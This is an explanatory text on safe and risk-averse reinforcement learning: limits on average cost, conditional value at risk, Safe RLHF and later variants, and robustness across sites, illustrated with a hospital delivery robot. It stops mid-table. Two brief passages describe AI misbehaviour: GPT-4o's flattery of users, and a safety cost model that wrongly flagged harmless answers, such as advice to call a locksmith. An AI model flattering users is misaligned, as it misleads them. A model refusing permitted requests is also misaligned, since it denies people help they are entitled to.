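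When the cost varies a lot between episodes, a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25. The multiplier depends only on the average, so it would be the same for a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode.

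They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25 on average cost. For each trained policy, they ran 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR). These averages were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. However, only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task kept its average cost under the limit, so the high figures are partly due to the algorithms failing at what they were trained to do. That one had a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. It had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 when three other algorithms earned about 25.

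### Limits on probability and on every episode

Wachi and colleagues describe several stricter kinds of limit. One restricts the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. Another requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode (strictly, with probability 1). Suppose the hospital counts near misses and sets the limit at five per shift. The table shows three invented patterns.

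| Near misses per shift | Average at most 5 | More than 5 in at most 1% of shifts | Never more than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| 4, but 30 in 0.5% of shifts | Meets it | Meets it | Breaks it |
| 0, but 30 in 10% of shifts | Meets it | Breaks it | Breaks it |

For serious collisions, a limit on probability adds little. If a shift has at most one collision, the average number of collisions equals the probability of one, so the hospital could still run Fast in 1 per cent of shifts. In general, the probability of entering an unsafe state never exceeds the expected number of steps spent in one. Engineers can therefore enforce a limit on probability with methods designed for averages, although the result may be stricter than they intended.

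Direct methods are harder to build, but they have run on physical robots. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deploys policies on humanoid and aerial robots and requires them to have at least a chosen probability of staying within a safe set for the whole episode.

If a limit on every episode applied to collisions, the hospital's robots would have to stay parked, since even Careful has one collision in 100,000 shifts. Such a limit makes more sense for things the robot controls, such as its speed near patients. Wachi and colleagues also describe limits that apply at each step and can vary over time, as a speed limit changes along a road.

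The agent may need to know how much of its budget it has spent, as with the running totals for the two wards. In a small example from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020), an action with an expected cost of 0.5 satisfies an average budget of 0.5 but is the wrong choice when the episode ends as soon as the actual cost exceeds the budget.

An agent that is told its remaining budget may still exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming tried this on a navigation task full of hazards, with a penalty once the budget ran out, along with three other ways of tightening the limit. With all four, return fell towards zero while the worst tenth of episodes stayed far above the limit. Tightening worked much better on simulated running tasks, where even an ordinary multiplier with a lower limit could make the worst episodes safe without ruining the return. They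 suggest that the difference depends on whether the agent can often complete an episode both safely and well.

### Leaving the limit open

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often assume safety constraints without specifying them. A budgeted Markov decision process leaves the level of the limit open during training. The agent learns a policy for every level, and the owner chooses one after seeing what each would cost. For the hospital, the options look like this:

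| Limit | Shifts that use Fast | Deliveries per shift | Collisions in 100,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 shifts | 0% | 88.0 | 1 |
| 1 in 50,000 shifts | 1% | 88.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 shifts | 9% | 89.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 shifts | 49% | 93.9 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 shifts | 100% | 100.0 | 100 |

A manager who is asked for an acceptable injury rate might say 1 in 10,000 because it sounds small. The table shows that this limit would allow roughly one more delivery per shift than Careful, and nine more injuries per 100,000 shifts.

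*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) trains a policy that takes the budget as an input and chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. Among policies that stay within the budget, the best is the one with the highest return, with ties broken by lower cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) has the agent choose only actions whose expected future cost fits within the remaining budget. It proves that this keeps the expected total cost within the starting budget, though a single episode can still exceed it.

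Language models can read the budget as text. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), each observation states the agent's original budget and how much is left. The agents adapted to budgets not seen in training without being retrained. An agent can track its spending against these budgets as it goes, but a robot that has not yet hit anyone has no comparable running total.

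### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of these ideas in language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns its reward from people's preferences. Safe RLHF separates helpfulness from harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to commit a crime is harmless but unhelpful.

Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69 per cent of the helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of the safety judgements, compared with 62 per cent when a single ranking had to cover both.

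The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a separate cost model $C$ on the safety labels and harmlessness rankings, with positive values for harmful answers and negative values for harmless ones. They wanted every answer to satisfy $C \le 0$, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only that the average cost stay below a threshold and enforced this with a multiplier.

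They put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the training data. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In comparisons by human judges, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, the final model would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

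To check whether the moving multiplier mattered, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the comparison, still rated them below Safe RLHF. The multiplier's final value is itself a weight, so a finer search might have found a fixed weight that did as well, but using a moving multiplier meant the developers did not have to search.

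The experiment shows that a limit can greatly reduce a common harm, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. A limit on the average cost is poorly suited to rare harms because extra caution in harmless conversations can offset a disaster elsewhere. For example, if 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0.

### Later versions of Safe RLHF

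Researchers have since changed almost every part of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle both images and text. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each hard constraint its own multiplier and studies how to make the final policy converge. Convergence would help reduce the switching between Fast and Careful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as it writes an answer.

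Other versions address how sure developers can be that the limit holds. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for uncertainty to the measured cost during training, then test the finished model on prompts they had set aside. If the upper confidence bound on its average cost is too high, the algorithm returns no model. With five increasingly strict limits, this method produced a safe model every time, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest. However, the researchers ran each test only once.

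The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test, and it still concerns only the average. That experiment's test used 4,000 prompts, so a harm that occurs in 1 answer in 100,000 would have about a 96 per cent chance of not appearing, and the confidence bound would then not reflect it.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, go back to a fixed penalty but apply it only above the limit:

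$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit. If $\lambda$ is at least the largest possible reward divided by $\epsilon$, the policy also exceeds the limit by no more than $\epsilon$. In the hospital, any $\lambda$ above 2,020 would hold collisions at exactly one per 50,000 shifts, without $\lambda$ moving up and down. But the best policy would still use Fast 1 per cent of the time, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average.

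They also criticise Safe RLHF's cost model, which is trained on rankings. Even when two answers are both harmless, it has to score one as worse, which can push that answer into the unsafe range. They also found that it overreacts to certain words. For example, it marked as unsafe an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Their replacement is trained on plain labels of safe or unsafe. In comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people judged their language model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 677 times and more harmful 455 times. Since they changed both the cost model and the penalty, this comparison can't show how much the penalty contributed.

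In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object to limiting the average cost because an average can miss rare catastrophic events. Their method compares the new model with a reference model by sorting each model's costs from lowest to highest and measuring how much the new model improves at each point. It requires the total improvement to reach a set level. In their experiments, this method produced answers that were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful.

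However, the total counts only improvements, so a model that became slightly safer in nearly every conversation and much more dangerous in 1 in 100,000 could still pass. Chittepu and colleagues note that a high total does not prove the new model is better at every point. Their method can give the worst outcomes more weight, but it estimates the costs from sampled answers, so an outcome missing from the sample has no effect at any weight.

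## How can training target the worst outcomes instead of the average?

Training with a limit on average cost still maximizes average return. Another approach replaces that average with a measure of how bad the worst episodes are. Investors and insurers developed such measures because an investment that does well in most years can still ruin them in a bad one.

### Two measures of a bad shift

An ordinary shift returns 80 under Fast and 78 under Careful. A serious collision carries a penalty of 1,000, so a shift with a collision returns −920 under Fast and −922 under Careful. Even with this penalty, Fast has the higher average return, 79 against 77.99 for Careful.

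The value at risk (VaR) marks the upper edge of the worst episodes. At level $\alpha$, it is the lowest return $g$ such that at least a share $\alpha$ of episodes return $g$ or less:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \min\{\, g : \Pr(G \le g) \ge \alpha \,\}.$$

At the 1 per cent level, the value at risk is 80 for Fast and 78 for Careful, so this measure also favours Fast. Only 0.1 per cent of Fast's shifts include a collision, which means the cutoff for the worst 1 per cent falls among its ordinary shifts. Value at risk would therefore favour Fast even if the collision penalty were a million.

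Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share of episodes, here the worst 1 per cent of shifts. Careful scores far better than Fast by this measure. Collisions occur in a tenth of Fast's worst shifts, so its CVaR is $0.1 \times (-920) + 0.9 \times 80 = -20$. They occur in one in a thousand of Careful's worst shifts, so its CVaR is $0.001 \times (-922) + 0.999 \times 78 = 77$.

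Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend evaluating policies with CVaR, but they describe it loosely, as looking at "a given percentile" of the rewards. An engineer who took this literally would calculate the 1st percentile, which is the value at risk, and choose Fast.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that makes CVaR much easier to work with. They wrote it for losses on investment portfolios. For returns, where higher is better, it becomes

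$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{z}\left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ z - G)\big] \right\}.$$

The calculation takes the average amount by which episodes fall short of a threshold $z$, divides it by $\alpha$, and subtracts the result from $z$. The CVaR is the highest value that any threshold gives. For Fast at the 1 per cent level, a threshold of 80 gives an average shortfall of 1 and a value of 80 − 100 = −20. A threshold of 0 gives −92, and a threshold of 100 gives −2,000 because every shift falls short of it. The best threshold is 80, which is also the value at risk.

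An algorithm can therefore adjust the threshold and the policy together, without first calculating the value at risk. The formula also handles ties correctly, unlike the common shorthand that defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the value at risk. Every Fast shift returns 80 or less, so the shorthand would include all of them and give 79, the ordinary average.

The ranking of the two policies depends on the level:

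| Share of shifts counted | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.00 | 77.99 |
| Worst 50% | 78.00 | 77.98 |
| Worst 1% | −20 | 77 |
| Worst 0.1% | −920 | 68 |
| Worst 0.001% | −920 | −922 |

Fast is still narrowly ahead over the worst half of shifts, and Careful overtakes it at about 49.5 per cent. In the last row Fast is ahead again, because the worst 1 in 100,000 shifts all involve a collision under either policy, and Fast's deliveries offset slightly more of the penalty. So an owner who chose the most extreme level for safety would get the more dangerous policy.

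### How the level changes the penalty

In this example, the level works as a multiplier on the penalty. If a policy returns $g$ on an ordinary shift and has a collision with probability $p$, and if $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = g - \frac{p\,P}{\alpha},$$

where $P$ is the penalty. Counting only the worst 1 per cent of shifts makes a penalty of 1,000 act like a penalty of 100,000 in an ordinary average. This happens to be the figure the hospital reached earlier by pricing an injury in money. At the 1 per cent level, any penalty above 20.2 is enough to select Careful, compared with about 2,020 when training uses the average.

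This partly protects an owner who has set the penalty too low. The hospital still has to choose the penalty $P$, but now it also has to choose $\alpha$, and the ranking depends on their ratio.

CVaR also protects against wrong probabilities. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of what happens at each step, but can't make any whole episode more than $\eta$ times as likely as before. They prove that the average under the worst such changes equals the CVaR at level $1/\eta$.

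For the hospital, the worst 1 per cent corresponds to an adversary who can make any shift up to 100 times as likely. Fast's collision rate could then rise from 1 shift in 1,000 to 1 in 10, which would lower Fast's average to 80 − 100 = −20, the same as its CVaR. Engineers who think their estimate of the collision rate could be wrong by a factor of 100 therefore have a reason to choose the 1 per cent level.

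### Learning from the worst episodes

An algorithm needs to know how to change a policy to raise its CVaR. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a way to estimate this from recorded episodes. It adapts the policy gradient, the standard way of adjusting a policy directly:

1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy and sort them by return.
2. Find the return $v$ at the edge of the worst share $\alpha$. With 1,000 episodes and a level of 5 per cent, this is the 50th lowest.
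3. Discard every episode with a return above $v$.
4. For each remaining episode, calculate how far its return $G_i$ is below $v$, and make the actions in it less probable in proportion.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

In symbols, the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ follows

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i\,:\,G_i \le v} (G_i - v)\,\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

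where the last part is the direction that makes the actions in episode $i$ more probable. Since $G_i - v$ is never positive, the update moves the policy the other way.

Tamar and colleagues show that running an ordinary policy gradient on the worst episodes alone, without subtracting $v$, can produce an arbitrarily large error. A change in the policy also changes which episodes are among the worst, and subtracting $v$ accounts for this. Even with the subtraction, the estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

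The method was tested on Tetris, with the scoring changed to reward risk. Clearing one line earned 1 point and clearing four at once earned 16, so a player could gain by leaving a deep gap in the blocks and waiting for the piece that fills it. If the piece doesn't come, the stack gets dangerously high. The new method was set to improve the average score over the worst 5 per cent of games, and was compared with an ordinary policy gradient that started from the same partly trained policy. The new method ended with a lower average score overall but a higher average over its worst games. The biggest difference between the final policies was that the new method's policy avoided building deep gaps.

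Tamar and colleagues chose this scoring to bring out the difference, so the experiment shows that the method can produce sensible caution, but not how much caution usually lowers performance.

The method discards most of its data. At the 1 per cent level, it uses only ten shifts from a batch of 1,000. If the policy is Fast, the batch may well contain no collisions. Every shift then returns 80, every difference from $v$ is zero, and the policy doesn't change. If there is one collision, that shift determines the whole update. Tamar and colleagues reduced the problem in Tetris by drawing bad games more often and correcting for this with importance sampling. This change more than doubled the speed of learning at the 1 per cent level with 200 games in each batch.

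### How training can miss a good strategy

Discarding the better episodes can also hide the behaviour that the agent needs to learn. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a small maze. The agent loses a point for each step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The short route has the better average return, but the long route is better over the worst 5 per cent of episodes.

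Tamar and colleagues' algorithm, set to learn from the worst 5 per cent of episodes, failed to learn the long route. At times during training, the agent took that route in up to half of the episodes, but those episodes went well, so none was among the worst 5 per cent and the algorithm discarded them. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes. These episodes all returned −32, which equalled the threshold, so the algorithm learned nothing from them.

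Larger batches don't help, because Greenberg and colleagues prove that once enough episodes share the same lowest return, the chance of escaping shrinks exponentially with the number of episodes in a batch. In their example, a quarter of episodes share that return and training uses the worst 5 per cent of each 400-episode batch, so the chance of escaping within a million training steps is less than 1 in 10 million. Training could get stuck in the same way for a delivery robot that fails to leave its dock on a quarter of its shifts and never does worse than that.

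The proposed remedy, CeSoR, makes two changes. It begins training with all the episodes and narrows to the worst ones, reaching the target fraction after 80 per cent of training. It also samples difficult conditions more often, such as mazes where a guard charges a high fee, and learns during training which conditions are difficult. Reweighting corrects for the oversampling, and a fifth of each batch is drawn from the original distribution in case different conditions become difficult.

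The agent learned the long route through the maze only when training combined both changes. With only the gradual narrowing, it learned the short route, because early training rewarded a good average. With only the difficult conditions, training ignored successful runs as much as before.

Greenberg and colleagues also trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver closely without hitting it. The driver occasionally braked hard, and the goal was to improve performance in the worst 1 per cent of episodes. CeSoR reduced the average penalty in those episodes by 28 per cent compared with the other methods. It kept a greater distance and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with the ordinary policy gradient. But switching to a tail objective can also make the worst outcomes worse. Tamar and colleagues' algorithm was designed to improve the worst episodes, yet it did worse on them than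 the ordinary policy gradient, which optimises the average return.

CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions. Engineers can fill a simulated corridor with patients who step out without looking, but they can't do that on a real ward. The method also oversamples only the conditions that the engineers thought to vary.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Another family of algorithms, distributional reinforcement learning, uses all the episodes. It estimates the range of returns that could follow an action and how likely each is, whereas an ordinary value function estimates only their average. In one common design, a network has many outputs for each action, and each output estimates a different quantile, such as the return that 10 per cent of episodes fall below.

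To learn from a step, the algorithm discounts the returns predicted from the next state, adds the reward just received, and moves its current predictions towards the results. After many updates, the predictions approximate the whole distribution of returns. A cautious agent compares actions by the average of their lowest predicted returns.

Suppose a robot approaches a corner and the network predicts four equally likely returns for each action:

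| Action | Predicted returns | Average | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | −2, 12, 13, 13 | 9 | −2 |
| Slow down | 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8.5 | 8 |

A robot that chooses actions by their average outcome cuts the corner, while one that chooses by the worst quarter of outcomes slows down. The engineers can change that fraction without collecting new data, but they will need to update the predictions once the robot behaves differently.

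Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it would be straightforward to extend such a method to CVaR. The code change is small, but the network also has to represent the rare event. If it has 100 evenly spaced outputs, the lowest typically represents the return that 0.5 per cent of episodes fall below. For Fast that return is 80, so the predictions would not reflect a collision that happens in 0.1 per cent of shifts. Representing the collisions would require more than 500 outputs, and enough collisions in the data to train the lowest one. Greenberg and colleagues also tested distributional algorithms and found limitations similar to those of policy gradients.

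Another problem is that comparing the lowest outputs at each step doesn't maximise the CVaR of the whole episode.

### Why the tail cannot be worked out step by step

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the fact that the expected return from a state is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected return from wherever that step leads. This lets them work out the best action one state at a time. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this principle fails for CVaR.

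A small example shows why. In the first half of a shift, a robot earns 0 if the lift breaks down and 40 if it doesn't, with equal probability. By the second half the lift is working again. The robot can then take a steady route that earns 20, or a variable one that earns 0 or 50 with equal probability. The hospital wants the highest average over the worst half of shifts. Each plan has four equally likely totals:

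| After earning 0 | After earning 40 | Totals | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 20, 20, 60, 60 | 20 |
| Variable | Variable | 0, 40, 50, 90 | 20 |
| Steady | Variable | 20, 20, 40, 90 | 20 |
| Variable | Steady | 0, 50, 60, 60 | 25 |

Under the best plan, the robot takes the variable route after a bad start and the steady route after a good one, although it faces the same choice in both cases. An agent that considered only the worst half of future outcomes would always take the steady route and score 20.

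Tamar and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Bäuerle and Ott, who proved that, under certain conditions, the agent can act optimally if its state includes a function of the reward it has collected so far. This works because, with the threshold $z$ fixed in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is the average of a utility that rises with the return up to $z$ and is flat above it. The only extra information the agent needs is how far its total is from $z$. Like the square root in Skalse and Abate's work, this utility has to apply to the total return. To track its total, the agent has to keep receiving rewards after deployment.

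The hospital may not want the resulting behaviour. Once a shift is certain to end below the threshold, the agent's best option is to maximise its average, and with a penalty of 1,000, Fast has the higher average. By this measure, a robot that had been driving carefully and then injured someone would do best to drive like Fast for the rest of its shift.

One way to avoid such reversals is to apply the risk measure at every step, to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) develops this approach and cites a result that only measures built this way are time-consistent, meaning that the agent has no reason to abandon its plan partway through. However, this makes the agent much more cautious. If ten steps each have an even chance of going badly, taking the worst half at each step means planning for all ten to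 go badly, which happens once in 1,024 episodes. Chow and colleagues call this very conservative, because the worst can happen at each step.

A different solution adds the current risk level to the state instead of the running total. At each step, an imaginary adversary divides up the risk by putting more weight on some next states than on others, and the risk level the agent uses to judge each state changes to match. This is attractive because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while a running total can take any value. The method was also supposed to give the best policy for every risk level at once.

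Other researchers adopted the idea widely, including for planning the motion of automated vehicles. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can give the wrong answer however finely an algorithm divides up the risk levels. In their counterexample, the agent receives 10 half the time, with no choice to make. Otherwise it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The aim is to maximize the average over the worst half of outcomes.

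If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of outcomes are all 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the losses, which occur 20 per cent of the time, and some of the 10s:

$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14 .$$

The best possible value is therefore 0, but the step-by-step method reports 4 because it gets the order of moves wrong. The agent should commit to a policy before the adversary chooses the worst weights for that policy. In the step-by-step method, the agent chooses its action after the adversary has chosen the weights, which makes the task look easier than it is. At the weights that give 4, the method rates the gamble and the certain 0 as equally good, so it could select the gamble and end up with −14.

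Hau and colleagues confirm that the step-by-step calculation correctly measures the CVaR of a fixed policy and fails only when an algorithm uses it to choose a policy. Their result doesn't affect methods that track accumulated reward, and a similar calculation works for value at risk. But value at risk is little help to the hospital, because at the 1 per cent level it is unaffected by Fast's collisions. Chow and colleagues' result about wrong probabilities still holds, because it concerns what CVaR means, not how to optimise it.

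### Risk-averse training of language models

Treating a chatbot's answer as a complete episode with one reward at the end avoids much of the step-by-step problem. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model on its worst responses to make toxic ones less likely. The paper criticizes methods that limit average harm, partly because they need two separate reward models. It borrows the gradual start from Greenberg and colleagues, using all the data early in training so that the model learns to write successful answers as well as harmless ones.

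That method trains a model for one level of risk. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes the level as an input. For each prompt, the algorithm draws a level at random and the model writes several answers for that level. A second, smaller network predicts the threshold $z$ for that prompt and level, and training improves both networks using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. After training, a developer could choose a strict level for medical advice and a looser one for creative writing.

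They tried stating the level in the prompt and building it into the model, where the level determined how several sets of parameter changes were mixed. The second approach was more reliable, and the model closely matched others trained for one level each. The main experiments used a language model with only 70 million parameters, but tests on models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters gave similar results.

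The objective has a gap, however. It takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over the prompts:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x, Y)\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $Y$ is the model's answer, and $G$ is the reward less a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 always draws a harmful answer and the others never do. If the answers to any one prompt all earn the same, the worst of them are no different from the rest, and the objective equals the ordinary average at every level. The method guards against an occasional bad answer to a common question, but gives no extra weight to a rare question that the model always answers badly.

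### What caution costs

A more cautious policy usually performs somewhat worse on average, as Careful does in the hospital and the cautious policy did in Tetris. Greenberg and colleagues also trained agents to decide how many servers to run for an online service with rare surges in demand. The ordinary policy gradient ran four by default, and the service was slow during surges. Tamar and colleagues' algorithm ran eight at all times. CeSoR ran five and added more during surges, and its worst episodes went better than those of the other two. So some of the average performance that cautious policies lose may be due to a poor algorithm rather than to caution itself.

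An owner who wants to limit the loss in average performance can combine the average and the CVaR, as *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) does. If the hospital's score is a weighted average of the two, with CVaR taken over the worst 1 per cent of shifts, Careful has the best score once CVaR's weight is just over 1 per cent.

*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) instead treats CVaR as a constraint, which shares a problem with limits on the average. If the hospital requires the worst 1 per cent of shifts to average at least 70, it can still run Fast on about 7 per cent of shifts. Maximising CVaR doesn't have this problem, because a random mixture of two policies never has a higher CVaR than the better of the two.

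The choice of level has no technical answer. Liu and colleagues argue that no single level is likely to suit every application and user, so they leave it adjustable. An adjustable level is convenient when the person who sets it also bears the risk. But in the hospital, a manager could loosen the level to speed up deliveries, and the added risk would fall on patients in the corridor.

A tail measure also depends entirely on what the reward includes. The hospital's original reward has no term for collisions, so the effect of CVaR depends on how many deliveries the robot loses after a collision. If a collision ends the shift with a return of 0, Fast averages 72 over its worst 1 per cent of shifts and Careful averages 77.92. Training on CVaR would then select Careful, although the ordinary average would hardly change. The advantage of a tail measure is that it can magnify a side effect that the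 average hides, but here it does so enough to change the choice only if a collision lowers the return by at least 20.2 points. If staff quickly clear the corridor and the robot loses only five deliveries, Fast averages 79.5 and Careful about 78, so training selects Fast.

Harm that people rate highly is even harder to target. Users tended to like GPT-4o's flattery at first, so training on the lowest-rated answers would probably have missed the flattering ones.

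## How can a system be made to work for every user, robot or site?

If engineers pool shifts from every building, CVaR, the average over the worst share of episodes, is the same whether the worst shifts are scattered at random across the fleet or nearly all come from one building. In the second case, the people in that building have no reason to expect a better shift tomorrow.

### Bad luck and badly served sites

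Suppose the robots' supplier is choosing one policy to run at 50 hospitals. The first candidate, Specialist, gets a return of 82 per shift at 49 of them. The fiftieth has heavy fire doors that Specialist handles badly, so a robot there makes 2 deliveries per shift and uses 20 units of energy, for a return of −18. The second candidate, Generalist, gets 76 per shift at every hospital. The third, Unlucky, gets 82 on 49 shifts in 50 and −18 on the other, but its failures happen at random at every hospital.

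| Policy | Average | Worst 10% of shifts | Worst five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 80 | 62 | 62 |
| Unlucky | 80 | 62 | 80 |
| Generalist | 76 | 76 | 76 |

Specialist and Unlucky produce the same mix of shifts, so no statistic that pools the shifts can tell them apart. The last column averages the shifts at each site first and then looks at the worst sites:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha^{\,\tau}\big(\mathbb{E}[\,G \mid \tau\,]\big),$$

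where $\tau$ is a task instance, here a site. The inner average removes luck, and what remains is the difference between sites.

The inner average also hides rare catastrophes. If Fast ran at all 50 sites with a penalty of 1,000 for a serious collision, every site would average 79, so even the worst site would score higher than Careful's 77.99. An owner who cares about both problems has to measure the worst shifts as well as the worst sites.

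### Breaking results down by group

The simplest way to find the fiftieth site is to list the results for each site, but this step is easy to overlook in practice. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed a robustness measure that averages a policy's return over several altered test environments, and Specialist would beat Generalist on it by 80 to 76. They list the worst case over those environments as a separate measure.

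Results have to be broken down at the level where the fault occurs. If the supplier reported results for five regions of ten hospitals, the region with the heavy doors would average 72 and the others 82. A manager might attribute the lower average to an older building or a busy month.

It also takes repeated shifts to tell whether a failure was due to the site or to chance. After one shift at each site, Specialist and Unlucky could look identical. A second shift at the failing site would nearly always distinguish them, because Unlucky would fail there again only 1 time in 50. But after ten shifts at each site, Unlucky would have failed at least once at about nine sites, and those sites would average 72 or less even though none is worse than the rest. Small groups of shifts therefore produce false alarms as well as missed problems.

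Small groups also have little influence on training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues showed this for a language model's reward model in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, fitted one reward model to everyone's choices, and varied the groups' relative sizes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
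| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

At a 10:1 ratio, the reward model is less accurate than chance for the minority. But a developer who tested it on users in the same proportion would see an overall accuracy of 0.689, slightly higher than the 0.686 for equal groups. *MixDPO* (2026) similarly reports that overall measures of alignment hide differences between subgroups because they give most weight to the most frequent comparisons.

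Often nobody knows which group a person belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues handle this by starting with several reward models and assigning each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They then refit each model to the people assigned to it and repeat. In an easy case, with two groups of equal size and the number of groups given in advance, all users were in the right group after four rounds.

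### What happens to a policy when the body changes

Machines of the same design also differ, and they change as they wear. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested policies that D4PG had learned on the four simulated bodies by altering one physical property of a body at a time. They lengthened the pole on the cart, changed the walker's thighs and torso, made the four-legged robot's torso denser, and varied friction and joint stiffness. The policies failed completely in many cases.

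They then varied one property during training, giving it a new value in each episode. At the mildest of four levels, the pole was between 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal length, and at the harshest between 0.3 and 3 times. Some runs drew the values at random, while others let the property drift upwards and then reset, like a machine that wears out and is repaired. Wider variation slowed learning for both algorithms on all the bodies.

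### Planning for the worst dynamics

A robust Markov decision process builds the variation into the objective. Engineers specify a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics, meaning rules for how the environment responds to an action, and score a policy by its return under the worst of them:

$$J_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi),$$

where $J_p(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under dynamics $p$. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the dynamics of the 50 hospitals, Specialist scores −18 and Generalist 76. Engineers do not have to say how likely each member of the set is, which is convenient when they don't know.

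The usual version assumes an opponent who picks new dynamics at every step, which can make the policy prepare for something impossible. Suppose some hospitals have slow lifts and others have slippery floors, but none has both, and each fault reduces a robot's deliveries by 10. The opponent can slow the lift and then make the floor slippery, so the policy plans for a loss of 20 that occurs at no site. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions tend to be too conservative, and point to "soft-robust" methods as a milder alternative.

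### Training on the worst simulated variants

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy on a share of the worst cases instead of the single worst case. The main test used a simulated one-legged hopper with varying torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. In each round of training, the algorithm draws 240 versions of the hopper and runs one episode on each. After the first 100 rounds, it updates the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst 10 per cent. The first 100 rounds use every episode, because starting with only the worst ones made learning unstable.

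They tested the finished policies on a grid of different bodies:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical body | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
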